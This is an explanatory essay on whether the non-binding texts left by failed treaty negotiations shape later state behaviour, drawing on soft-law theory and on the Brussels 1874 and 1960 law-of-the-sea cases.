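# Do the non-binding results of failed treaty talks change what states do later?

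## What failed treaty talks leave behind, and how to tell whether it mattered

A treaty is a written agreement through which states accept legal duties toward one another. Negotiating one among many states takes years and often fails. Failed talks still usually produce a text, such as a chair's draft, a list of principles, a declaration, or a treaty that governments signed but their parliaments never approved. These texts are not legally binding. Diplomats often present them as a first step toward law, while sceptics see them as a polite way to close a failed conference. Judging which view is right requires knowing what states did afterwards and whether they would have done it anyway.

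### How states make a treaty

The BBNJ Agreement (for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction"), which covers marine life in the high seas, went through every stage. It began with a mandate, a decision in which states set the subject of the talks and sometimes the legal form of the result. In June 2015 the UN General Assembly decided that the result should be an "international legally binding instrument". Forteau's *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2024) lists that resolution beside similar mandates on business and human rights (2014) and plastic pollution (2022).

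A chair then usually drafts one working document from the delegations' proposals, with square brackets around any words that someone has yet to accept. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, describe this process in the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. The chair compiled the parties' positions, most of them in brackets, and many of those passages survived into the final agreement.

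Adoption then fixes the wording. The conference on the high seas adopted the BBNJ Agreement on 19 June 2023, according to the notice *Preparatory Commission* (2026), and states could sign it from that September. Neither adoption nor signature makes a treaty binding. A signatory undertakes only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state formally accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The BBNJ Agreement needed sixty ratifications and entered into force on 17 January 2026, more than ten years after the mandate.

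A signature is weak evidence of what a state as a whole has accepted. Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 multilateral treaties from 1990 to 2005 and found that states that took a larger part in the negotiations were more likely to sign but no quicker to ratify. They attribute this to diplomats growing attached to the text they helped write and the bargains they struck, an attachment that parliaments at home don't share. Established Western democracies dominate the list of frequent signatories, while the new democracies of Eastern Europe head the list of ratifiers.

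### The consensus rule

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, an international conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Many forums use a different rule, such as consensus, under which the chair asks whether anyone objects and the text passes if nobody does. A state can therefore let through a text it dislikes by staying silent, or block the text alone by objecting. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum in Geneva where states discuss autonomous weapons, works by consensus.

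In August 1996 India used its veto to block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body. The veto applied only there, so Australia could take the same text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted it by a large majority the following month.

Most of the consensus rule's influence comes earlier and doesn't show in the voting record, because delegates who expect an objection soften the wording in advance. Still, Elsig and Milewicz argue that consensus gives every delegation a reason to propose wording and makes it harder for strong states to ignore weak ones. Another argument for consensus in arms control is that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a ban adopted over the objections of the main military powers may not constrain any state that has the weapon. But consensus also lets those powers keep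 a subject in the forum for years without agreeing to anything.

### Four kinds of failure

Talks can fail in at least four ways:

- The states adopt no text. In 2001 talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention stopped after the United States rejected the chair's draft.
- The states downgrade the treaty to principles or a declaration. At Rio in 1992 governments that had discussed a forest convention adopted a "Non-legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles" in its place.
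- Governments sign a treaty and do not ratify it. The leading naval powers signed the Declaration of London, a code for blockade and the seizure of ships, in 1909, and none of them ratified it.
- Supporters move the text to another forum, as Australia did with the test ban.

The same treaty text can be blocked during negotiation and again at ratification. The test-ban treaty got around the veto in Geneva, but its terms require 44 named states to ratify it before it enters into force, and several of them have not.

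Failed treaty talks can leave behind four rather different kinds of text, and the question of whether "non-binding texts work" covers all of them. Sometimes the only result is a chair's text, a draft or summary that the chair issues on his or her own responsibility. It can be detailed and demanding because nobody had to agree to it. Guiding principles are short, general statements that negotiators adopt instead of detailed rules or on the way to them. Everyone has agreed to them, and they usually require little. A political declaration is a public statement of intent that governments deliberately write so that it is not law. An unratified treaty is written as precisely as law and signed by governments, and lacks only ratification.

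### What "non-legally binding" means

The International Law Commission, which the General Assembly established in 1947 to develop and codify international law, took up the topic of non-legally binding international agreements in 2023 and appointed Forteau to lead the study. It provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* gives their definition of such an agreement as a written agreement between states, international organisations, or both, which "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law.

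If a state breaks a binding agreement, the other parties have a legal claim against it, whereas if it breaks a non-binding one, they can complain, retaliate within the law or withdraw their own cooperation. Forteau has no doubt that a participant may also walk away from a non-binding agreement at any time, though he leaves open whether the principle of good faith rules out doing so arbitrarily.

The words "as such" took some negotiating. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting, explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that a non-binding agreement creates no duty by itself but may still have legal relevance elsewhere, for instance as evidence of how states read a treaty that already binds them. The phrase "under international law" leaves room for legal effects under domestic law. A government can put the words of a non-binding declaration into a statute or a standing order,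 which then binds its own officials and soldiers.

Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended, and its title is a poor guide to that. In 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty. In May 2025 it held that a signed document titled "Convention", which Gabon relied on in a boundary dispute with Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with the force of law. A clause stating that the text is not binding helps a good deal. Forteau had proposed calling such a clause "sufficient", but the International Law Commission changed this to "normally sufficient" because a text may disclaim legal force in one article and provide for the legal settlement of disputes in another. Without such a clause, intent has to be judged from the evidence as a whole. Members quoted in the Commission's *Non-legally binding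 international agreements* (2025) mentioned signs including the terms used, the circumstances, the participants' later conduct, final clauses and registration with the United Nations.

The Commission's category covers only part of what failed talks leave behind. Forteau excludes treaties that are not yet in force, because they are meant to bind eventually. He also excludes texts with a single author, which would include a chair's draft, and documents in which governments state positions without committing to anything. He was unsure about texts that states adopt within a conference, as they usually do with declarations. "Non-binding text" is a wider term that covers all of these. It means any international text that creates no legal duty, whether states agreed on it or someone only proposed it.

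### What would count as an effect

One possible effect is a later binding rule, either in a treaty or in customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Santalova reports that some members of the Commission found the idea of legal consequences from a non-binding agreement paradoxical, while others pointed to the use of such agreements in interpreting treaties, in forming custom and as a step toward a treaty. Forteau is to propose draft conclusions on this question in 2027. Governments are wary of the Commission's work on the subject. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) summarises written replies in which some governments described flexibility and informality as the core value of such agreements.

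A text might also enter military doctrine, the manuals, directives and standing orders that tell armed forces how to fight. Soldiers follow these orders and seldom read treaties. A defence ministry can copy a rule into a manual without waiting for parliament to ratify a treaty, so doctrine can change even when the law has not.

The third kind of change is in conduct, such as whether a state lays mines, fells forests or builds missiles. Conduct is what most people care about, and it does not reliably follow from the other two. A government can ratify a rule and break it, or print a rule in its military manual that commanders abandon soon after a war starts. It can also give up a weapon that no rule forbids. The Commission offers little help with this last kind of change, because Forteau places the non-legal effects of agreements outside its work.

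### Three tests, and why none of them shows causation

To judge each of these effects, we need to know what the state would have done if the talks had left nothing behind. Nobody can observe that directly, but three tests narrow it down.

Textual inheritance is the reappearance of a failed draft's wording or structure in a later instrument. It is the most concrete of the tests, since anyone can compare two documents. An odd phrase or an unusual order of articles is hard to explain by chance, but two texts can also match because they share a common source. A Brazilian negotiator of the Cartagena Protocol, whom Elsig and Milewicz quote, was pleased to find that one article reproduced almost word for word the instructions his delegation had received from its capital "but had hesitated to table". A historian who found both texts would naturally conclude that Brazil had supplied the wording. Even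 real copying is evidence only that drafters found a text useful, and the later rule might have existed without it.

One test is whether the behaviour changed before the text was written. If a navy had already stopped a practice when its diplomats promised to stop it, the promise did not cause the change, unless the state changed course during the talks because it expected a result. A change that comes after the text is much weaker evidence that the text caused it. The General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in 1999, and by September 2001 it had 42 signatories. Three months after the attacks of 11 September it had 131, because the attacks had prompted states to sign.

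The third test is whether the state gave up something it wanted. This excludes promises that require nothing, and it is the best protection against the selection effect, in which a text appears to have influenced states that would have acted the same way without it. Signing alone often requires little sacrifice. In Elsig and Milewicz's account, the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases partly to show voters at home that it represented their interests, and the United States never ratified it. But outsiders can seldom see what a state wanted. A government may present scrapping a missile as a sacrifice when its generals considered the missile obsolete. The test can also miss real influence, because a government persuaded by a text may no longer want what it gives up, so the change would not look like a sacrifice.

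Together, the tests are better at ruling out influence than at establishing it. Suppose a navy copies the rules of an unratified treaty into its manual a year after the conference, and gives up a useful form of blockade as a result. It passes all three tests, because the wording matches, the timing fits and the navy gave something up. But its admirals may only have wanted to keep a powerful neutral out of the war, and have borrowed the treaty's rules because they were already written. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need the admiralty's own papers, or a comparison with a similar navy whose government did not attend the conference.

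## Why a text without legal force might matter, and why it might not

International lawyers call such texts soft law, as opposed to the hard law of treaties and custom, and they disagree about whether the term makes sense. The French jurist Prosper Weil thought such obligations were "simply not law at all". Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, prefer a continuum from fully binding treaties to purely political positions. Cases such as SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States declined to ratify but still followed, fall somewhere along it. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal grade agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much they let a third party interpret and enforce them. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt this scheme, under which a treaty also counts as soft if its terms are too vague to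 violate.

Most of this literature explains why states choose a non-binding text, but when treaty talks fail, at least some of the states wanted a treaty and didn't get one. The theories still apply, but less well, because a state that blocked the treaty may have objected to its legal form, its content, or both.

### A starting point for later talks

Some agreements need no enforcement because nobody gains by departing from them. Once the International Olympic Committee has picked a host city, the losing cities do not stage rival games. Game theorists call such a shared reference a focal point. Guzman and Meyer consider this the simplest reason soft law can work. Their example among states is a 1982 memorandum on ship inspections in port, whose 27 members follow the same procedures.

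A failed draft can be a focal point for bargaining even if it never guides conduct. Delegates who return to a subject after five years can work from the old draft instead of arguing every article again. It is the one text they have all read, and a delegation that wants to depart from it has to explain why. Abbott and Snidal list three routes to binding law: a non-binding text that hardens, a vague framework treaty that becomes more detailed, and a treaty among a few states that gains members. They also point out that states often prefer soft law "on its own terms", so a declaration isn't always meant to become a treaty.

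If drafts work this way, later treaties should repeat their structure and even their odd phrasing. This is less likely where states disagreed about who should bear the costs. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft and hard law tend to build on each other where powerful states agree. Where powerful states disagree, each promotes its own text in whichever forum suits it, so there may be two rival drafts and no focal point. This seriously limits the theory, since many talks fail because powerful states disagree.

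### Promises and reputation

When a government breaks its word, others trust its next promise less. This applies to declarations as well as treaties, though Guzman and Meyer accept the common view that soft law influences conduct less than binding law does, other things being equal.

The loss-avoidance theory offers a reason why states might choose a non-binding text even though it constrains them less. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, but when a state breaks a treaty and loses credibility, no other state gains an equal amount. The penalty is therefore a net loss to the parties taken together, and states that expect some breaches may do better with a promise that carries a smaller penalty if broken. So a government can refuse a binding agreement and still intend to keep its word in most circumstances.

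Reciprocity, where each side complies because the other does, does not require a legally binding text. It works best between two states that can watch each other. It does little for human rights, since no government will start punishing people under retroactive laws merely because another government has.

Both mechanisms depend on a promise, and a state that ignores a chair's text breaks no promise. A political declaration does contain promises, but they are easy to make. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, distinguishes the burdens of joining an agreement from the consequences of breaking it. A hard ratification fight is a burden of joining, and it shows other governments which states are serious, since a government that expected to cheat would not bother. Signing a declaration requires no such fight, so it reveals little about whether a state is serious. One would expect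 non-binding promises to hold where breaches are visible and the other side can respond, and to lapse when a government's interests change.

### Officials, judges and campaigners

Some scholars doubt that legal form matters much. In a debate over a book by Guzman, *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) summarised Guzman as claiming that hard law is like a promise on special red paper that everyone takes to be very serious. Raustiala objected that governments take great care over whether an agreement is binding, although they have other ways to strengthen or weaken a commitment. He explained this partly by domestic politics, since a binding agreement often needs the legislature's approval and campaigners may press for "real" treaties. Guzman and Meyer reply that most governments, including parliamentary and authoritarian ones, face few real checks on their power to make treaties.

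Officials can move faster when a text doesn't need ratification. Guzman and Meyer describe competition regulators who sign memoranda with their foreign counterparts, though they generally lack formal government approval to make a binding agreement. But Jan Klabbers, a lawyer whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, objected that soft law can be a smokescreen for officials exercising power at citizens' expense.

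Judges may use such a text to interpret binding law. Guzman and Meyer compare it to the committee reports that accompany American statutes, which courts consult although the reports are not law. Similarly, the non-binding guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, spell out what a vague export duty in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

To criticise their government, campaigners need a standard to judge it by and some information about what it is doing. Simmons describes a theory by the political scientist Xinyuan Dai in which even weak international bodies affect what governments do, because voters learn from their reports when a government has broken its commitments. The effect depends on many voters wanting compliance and on the reports containing something new. Most failed talks create no body to write reports, so campaigners have to collect the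 information themselves. The text is likely to matter most in countries with an interested ministry, independent courts or an organised campaign, and hardly at all elsewhere.

### How custom forms

A practice becomes customary international law only if states accept that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). Governments routinely put out a red carpet for a visiting president, for example, but nobody thinks the law requires it.

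A non-binding text can contribute to both the state practice and the acceptance as law (*opinio juris*) that create custom. It describes the conduct precisely enough for states to copy, and what governments say about it can serve as evidence that they regard the rule as law. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) quotes the lawyer Dinah Shelton's observation that non-binding pledges have sometimes supplied this evidence and have helped to settle the rule's content. Christine Chinkin, another lawyer, uses the term "emergent hard law" for principles that start out non-binding and that states later either write into a treaty or turn into custom through practice and *opinio juris*.

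The resulting customary rule would bind states that never endorsed the text, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Custom is therefore the only way a failed text might bind a state that was absent from the talks or said nothing. A state that openly vetoed the treaty is the most likely to count as a persistent objector.

Failed talks are also a poor start for customary law. The conference record shows governments declining to accept the rule as law, and a declaration that disclaims legal force is further evidence against *opinio juris*, the acceptance of a practice as law. A state that later follows the rule but describes this as its own policy adds to the practice but not to that acceptance. A sign that a custom was forming would be governments changing their explanation from "we choose to" to "the law requires us to". Few researchers have looked for this change.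 Simmons notes that political scientists have scarcely studied custom, partly because the argument can become circular, since a rule inferred from what states do cannot also explain why they do it.

### Weaker form, stronger content

The strongest case for non-binding texts is that they can demand more. Raustiala distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its substance (how much change it requires) and its structure (how it is monitored). An agreement either binds or doesn't, whereas substance and structure vary by degree. A binding treaty can require very little. In 2002, for example, the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on strategic weapons that the White House described as codifying reductions the two presidents had already announced.

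A state has more to lose by breaking a binding promise than a non-binding one, so it should be willing to concede something on substance if it is allowed to drop the binding form. Guzman and Meyer share Raustiala's view that in many circumstances a non-binding agreement will therefore change conduct more than a binding one. They add that states unsure whether today's rule will suit them later may prefer one that a leading state can revise by openly departing from it, without a formal renegotiation.

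A text without legal force may bring in states that would have stayed out of a treaty. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* attributes the American refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol partly to its binding targets, to which the Senate would not consent.

Whether any of this happens after failed talks depends on what the blocking state objected to. If it objected only to legal duties, the declaration should keep most of the last treaty draft's content. If it objected to the content, it has no reason to concede any of it, and the declaration will be weak in both content and legal force. Comparing the last treaty draft with the adopted text will often show which it was.

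### Promises that states already meant to keep

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, observed that states mostly comply with treaties although nobody punishes them for breaches. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration and unexpected events, and recommended helping states comply rather than imposing sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that the high compliance might only show that the treaties required little.

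In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. States also choose which rules to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on rules they expect to break.

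Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two states that each start with a tariff of 100 percent to show why deep agreements need enforcement. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each state gains by cheating. A 5 percent cut holds if a cheater can expect two periods of retaliation. The deepest cut that can hold is about 37 percent, and only if retaliation would last forever. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but in general deeper cuts need the threat of longer retaliation.

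One of the real cases that Downs and colleagues discuss is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and economists whom they cite concluded that the treaty codified reductions that polluters were already willing to make. The timing supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because firms and governments may have cut early in anticipation of the treaty. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, since they required large cuts and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system, whose behaviour would have supplied the comparison, no longer existed.

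This argument applies to any agreement without enforcement, including most treaties. For failed talks, it implies that states will sign a text that requires little change from them and then comply with it, so their compliance won't be evidence that the text influenced them.

### The selection effect in numbers

Selection also occurs when states choose whether to sign. In a hypothetical case, 100 states attend a conference that fails to agree on a treaty, and 50 of them sign a declaration against some practice.

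| Invented example | Complied before the declaration | Comply five years later | Would have complied five years later without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 signers | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 non-signers | 13 | 15 | 15 |

Five years later, 44 of the 50 signers (88 percent) comply, compared with 15 of the 50 non-signers (30 percent). Forty of the signers would have complied without the declaration, so it changed the behavior of four states and raised compliance among signers by 8 percentage points. The other 50 points of the 58-point gap are a difference between the two groups that the declaration did not cause.

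A researcher has to estimate the last column. Records of conduct before the conference help a great deal, because they show that compliance rose by six states among the signers and by two among the non-signers. If the signers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the non-signers, two of their six would have changed anyway, which leaves the correct answer of four.

That assumption may be wrong. Some signers may have signed because they were about to abandon the practice, which would make the estimate too high. The declaration may also have influenced states that did not sign it, which would make the estimate too low. The same before-and-after figures would also fit a declaration that changed the conduct of all eight states, six signers and two non-signers. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need planning documents from before the talks that show what each government intended,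 or a group of states that stayed out for reasons unrelated to the practice, such as an election that week. Simmons describes the statistical methods for handling selection as highly imperfect.

The effect can look trivial or substantial, because the four states that changed were 4 percent of the states at the conference but four of the ten signers that had anything to change.

Failed talks make the comparison even harder. Nobody signs a chair's text, and every participant in a consensus forum adopts its guiding principles, so there may be no non-signers to compare with. Similarly, the Carnegie Council article argues that measuring the effect of legal form would require varying an agreement's form while holding everything else constant, and that researchers have not managed this in decades of work.

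### A weak text in place of a strong one

A non-binding text could also make matters worse. A government under pressure for a treaty can present a declaration as its response. Ministers then have something to announce, journalists turn to other subjects, and opponents of a treaty can argue that states should give the declaration time to work. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls the extreme case an "empty institution", a body or agreement that governments design to have no power.

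Shaffer and Pollack document that states also use soft law more aggressively, promoting it to undermine existing hard law. They expect this where powerful states disagree, and their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. They think a growing body of soft law has this purpose.

It is hard to show that a weak text prevented a strong one, because the realistic alternative may have been no text at all. Also, if Raustiala is right that campaigners want real treaties, a declaration will not satisfy them for long. The best evidence that a weak text blocked a treaty would be that the treaty's opponents sponsored the text and then cited it as a reason not to negotiate.

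### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What should follow failed talks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | A later treaty repeats the draft's structure and odd phrases | Negotiators start afresh or from rival drafts |
| Reputation and reciprocity | States that endorsed the text keep to it where others can see and respond | They drop it without complaint or cost |
| Domestic use | The wording appears in manuals, statutes and judgments before any treaty | National rules stay the same, or already contained it |
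| Custom | Governments begin to describe the rule as law | Practice spreads, but governments still call it voluntary |
| Weaker form for stronger content | The text keeps the demanding parts of the last treaty draft | Content shrinks along with legal force |
| Promises already meant | Signers comply, but they were already doing so or planning to | States give up something they had planned to keep |
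| Weak text replaces strong | Pressure for a treaty fades, and opponents cite the text | Treaty talks resume with the text as their basis |

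## Tracing the wording: failed drafts that became law in 1899 and 1974

If a failed draft works as a focal point, its structure and odd phrases should turn up in later law. The clearest example is in the rules of land warfare, where a declaration of 1874 supplied much of a treaty of 1899. In the second case, a proposal that failed at the 1960 UN conference on the law of the sea became law through a court's judgment in 1974, without any treaty. Both cases are famous because the drafts eventually succeeded. Others did not, such as the 1923 rules on air warfare, which never became a treaty, so these two cases can show how a failed draft becomes law but not how often.

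### Brussels, 1874

On 27 July 1874, three years after the Franco-Prussian War ended, delegates of fifteen European states met in Brussels to examine a Russian draft on the laws of war. Czar Alexander II had initiated the conference. *The Brussels Peace Conference of 1874 and the modern laws of belligerent qualification* (2017) describes the ideal behind it as war between the professional armies of states. Within a month the delegates had adopted the draft with only minor changes, as a text of 56 articles. According to the Red Cross introduction to the *Brussels Declaration*, the states did not ratify the text because some governments would not accept it as binding.

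Britain explained its refusal at length. Its delegate had orders to stay out of any discussion of principles that states did not already accept. Baron Jomini replied for Russia that the conference meant only to confirm rules that everyone accepted. Lord Derby, the foreign secretary, disagreed in a dispatch quoted in the Pall Mall Gazette's *Russia and England* (1875). He saw "numerous innovations" in the articles and thought they would favour countries with large standing armies and compulsory military service. He also doubted that anyone could enforce such rules, since countries already at war could punish each other only through reprisals and neutrals would not intervene.

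Derby was particularly scornful of the articles on occupied territory. The delegates had argued over whether an army occupies only the land it controls or also land it merely claims, and had settled on balanced wording. Derby feared that people under occupation would find "such colourless phrases very inadequate protection" against a victorious enemy. He concluded that the interests of invader and invaded could not be reconciled, and Britain refused to attend a follow-up conference in St Petersburg. In July 1875 a minister told the House of Commons, according to Hansard, that Britain had received no further invitation. The Spectator had already dismissed the published proceedings as "of little interest" because they bound nobody.

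### From Oxford to The Hague

Lawyers kept the text in use after governments had dropped it. In the year the Declaration was adopted, the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists founded in 1873, appointed a committee to study it. The Institute's manual of the laws of war on land, issued at Oxford in 1880, updated and added to the Brussels text (Hayashi, *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, 2017). Because the Oxford Manual was a private document, it needed no government's approval.

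In 1898 Alexander's grandson, Nicholas II, proposed a peace conference, and 26 states met in The Hague from May to July 1899. Nicholas mainly wanted limits on armaments but failed to get them. The delegates did adopt the *Convention with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, with regulations annexed to it. In the preamble the governments wrote that they were acting in the same spirit as the Brussels conference "twenty-five years ago". Each state agreed to give its army instructions that matched the regulations. A second Hague conference revised the Convention in 1907.

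The Brussels articles on occupied territory became Articles 42 and 43 of the regulations:

| Point | Brussels 1874, Articles 1–3 | Hague 1899, Articles 42–43 |
|---|---|---|
| When an army occupies territory | When the territory is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army" | The same words |
| How far the occupation reaches | "where such authority has been established and can be exercised" | "where such authority is established, and in a position to assert itself" |
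| The ousted government's authority | "being suspended and having in fact passed" to the occupier | "having actually passed" to the occupier |
| The occupier's main duty | "restore and ensure, as far as possible, public order and safety" | "re-establish and insure, as far as possible, public order and safety" |
| Local laws | Keep the peacetime laws, and not change them "unless necessary" | Respect the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented" |

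The authentic text of both documents is French, so some of these differences come from the translators. In the second row, for instance, the 1899 English version uses "applies" where the French has *s'étend*, "extends", the verb used in the 1874 English version.

The last row is a real change. Under the 1874 text, an occupier who disliked a local law could argue that replacing it was necessary. From 1899, he had to show that something absolutely prevented him from respecting it. The rules on requisitions became stricter too. The 1874 text let an army that took goods from a town leave a receipt, but the Hague regulations required it to pay cash as far as possible. The 1899 delegates also added a ban on punishing a whole population for the acts of individuals.

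Other passages match too closely for their shared subject to explain. Article 13 of the Declaration lists seven forbidden acts, lettered (a) to (g), beginning with poison and ending with needless destruction of property. Article 23 of the Hague regulations lists the same seven in the same order. Both texts also contain a rule that soldiers who carry dispatches by balloon are not spies, which recalls the siege of Paris in 1870–71, when the city sent out its mail that way.

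### What the draft contributed to the Hague rules

The wording of the 1899 rules came from the 1874 Brussels conference, partly through the Oxford Manual. It is harder to tell whether states would have agreed to similar rules in 1899 if that conference had never met.

There are good reasons to think they might have. Both texts had an older source in the Lieber Code, the rules President Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863. Hayashi notes that many European powers later adopted the code and that it influenced the work at both Brussels and Oxford. A conference in 1899 could have started from it directly. The Declaration did not bring about the Hague conference either. Historians disagree about whether Nicholas was worried by the cost of modern war or by Russia's military weakness, but neither motive involved reviving the 1874 draft.

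Jomini and Derby had already argued over whether the Brussels articles stated existing law. Jomini held that they confirmed what everyone accepted, in which case Brussels recorded the law and the Hague conference only put it into a treaty. Derby held that at least some of the articles were new, which would mean that the later treaty turned proposals a great power had rejected into law. The British record supports Derby, since a government seldom fights so hard against rules it already follows. Yet in 1899 Britain was among the states that concluded the Convention, including the definition of occupation that Derby had found colourless.

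The delegates in 1899 handled the right of people to resist an invader differently from their predecessors in 1874. Belgium, a small country likely to be invaded, asked the conference to drop or revise several Brussels provisions on taxes and requisitions, and to leave resistance to the unwritten law of nations. Britain proposed an explicit right to resist, and Germany refused. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens then suggested a general statement that, in cases the rules did not cover, people remained under the protection of "the principles of international law", the laws of humanity and the public conscience. The conference put this statement in the preamble and declared that the articles on who counts as a lawful fighter should be read in the same sense. This did not settle the dispute of 1874, but it let states sign without conceding their side.

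Belgium's request also shows how the draft helped. Delegates came to The Hague with objections to particular provisions of a text they all knew, and they finished in about ten weeks. On armaments they had no comparable text and agreed on very little, though limits on armies and navies would also have required much more of the great powers.

The Brussels text probably made agreement quicker and the rules more detailed, but there is little sign that it made states want the rules. It is hard to say more because the conferences were 25 years apart and Russia convened both, so the effect of the draft cannot be separated from that of a patient sponsor.

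### One vote short in 1960

In 1958 the first UN Conference on the Law of the Sea adopted four treaties but did not settle how wide the territorial sea (the coastal waters over which a state is sovereign) could be, or how far from its coast a state could reserve fishing for its own boats. A second conference met in Geneva in March 1960 to settle both questions.

The United States and Canada proposed a compromise of six nautical miles of territorial sea plus six more of exclusive fishing. Foreign fleets already working in the outer six miles would have ten years to leave. Brazil, Cuba and Uruguay secured an amendment that let countries heavily dependent on fish claim "preferential fishing rights", a favoured share of the catch, beyond the twelve miles if stocks ran short. The vote was 54 in favour and 28 against, with five abstentions, according to de Castro (1974), in *Separate Opinion of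 Judge de Castro*. The proposal needed two thirds of the 82 votes cast, or 55, and failed by one.

Governments used the formula anyway. Within months Britain, whose trawlers fished off other countries' coasts, reached an agreement with Norway based on the failed proposal, including its ten-year transition. Britain then opened talks with Iceland, which had claimed twelve miles in 1958. According to the *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Humphrey Waldock* (1974), both sides referred to the Geneva formula at the opening meeting, and Britain suggested shortening the transition to five years because Iceland depended on fishing. In the settlement of March 1961, Britain dropped its objection to a twelve-mile zone, and its boats kept limited access for only three years. The two governments also agreed that either could take a dispute over any further extension to the International Court of Justice (ICJ),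 the UN court for cases between states.

### What the Court made of the failed vote

In 1972 Iceland extended its fishing zone to fifty miles, and Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Iceland denied that the Court had jurisdiction. In July 1974 the ICJ (1974) ruled by ten votes to four that Iceland could not exclude British fishing vessels beyond the twelve miles agreed in 1961.

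To reach that result, the judges had to state the customary law on fishing, which no treaty had fixed. They began with the conference that had failed by one vote. They held that the law had since developed through state practice "on the basis of the debates and near-agreements" at the conference, and that two concepts had become custom out of the "general consensus" it had revealed. One was a fishing zone, separate from the territorial sea, which a state could extend to twelve miles. The other was the preferential right of a coastal state especially dependent on its fisheries.

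The Court traced preferential rights back to 1958, when Iceland proposed the idea but failed to win the required majority. The conference instead adopted a resolution recommending something similar, and the judges called this resolution "the starting point of the law on the subject". The Court then followed the idea through the 1960 amendment and several later agreements among fishing states. Two of these, for the Faroe Islands and for Arctic cod, gave the coastal state an extra share of the catch.

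The Court also used the failed amendment to define the right. It required a coastal state to have "regard to the interests of any other State" fishing the same stocks. The judges inferred that a preferential right did not let a state exclude others, so Iceland's fifty-mile ban went too far. They ordered both countries to negotiate, with Iceland entitled to a preferential share and Britain keeping its established rights.

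The Court was much stricter about drafts that nobody had yet acted on. A third UN conference on the law of the sea had just opened, and many states had submitted proposals for wider zones. The Court treated these as statements of what governments wanted, and said it could not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". A failed text could therefore count as evidence of custom only once states had put it into practice.

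### Would coastal states have won twelve miles anyway?

The 1974 judgment is weaker evidence of the 1960 draft's influence than it first appears. The judges said the twelve-mile zone "appears now to be generally accepted", but did not survey state practice to prove it. They did not need to, because Iceland had secured twelve miles in the 1961 settlement and Britain had applied the same limit to its own waters since 1964.

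Five judges who voted with the majority looked more closely at state practice in their *Joint Separate Opinion* (Forster, Bengzon and colleagues, 1974). They agreed that a general practice had grown up around the failed proposal, and dated it to the mid-1960s, when states with distant-water fleets stopped challenging twelve-mile zones. But they thought this showed only that a state could safely claim twelve miles, not that twelve was the maximum. By their count, 30 to 35 coastal states already claimed more, and another 20 to 25 had taken positions inconsistent with a maximum. Britain had cited only about 24 countries in favour of one.

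The 1960 compromise would have given coastal states the wider fishing zone they wanted in return for a fixed limit on the territorial sea. They got the zone, but the limit never became law, and the breadth of the territorial sea was still on the agenda in 1974. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Petrén*, Petrén (1974) complained that the Court had not answered Britain's main question, which was whether international law allowed Iceland to extend its fishing zone at all.

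Claims to wider zones were also spreading well before 1960. De Castro traced them to September 1945, when President Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf and a right to set up fishery conservation zones beyond the territorial sea. Mexico made its own claim a month later, Argentina followed in 1946, and Nicaragua claimed sovereignty out to 200 miles in 1947. Iceland passed its law on continental shelf fisheries in 1948 and announced its twelve-mile zone nearly two years before the vote in Geneva. Judged by timing, the coastal states did not change course because of the 1960 draft.

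The case of Britain and the other distant-water states is different. Britain gave up fishing grounds that its boats had used for centuries, and it did so on the terms of the Geneva formula. But Iceland was enforcing its zone at the time, with repeated incidents at sea, and de Castro thought that Britain accepted twelve miles only as a negotiated concession to a country that depended on fishing. This pressure would very likely have forced some retreat even without a conference. The draft provided a distance and a timetable that both sides could present as reasonable.

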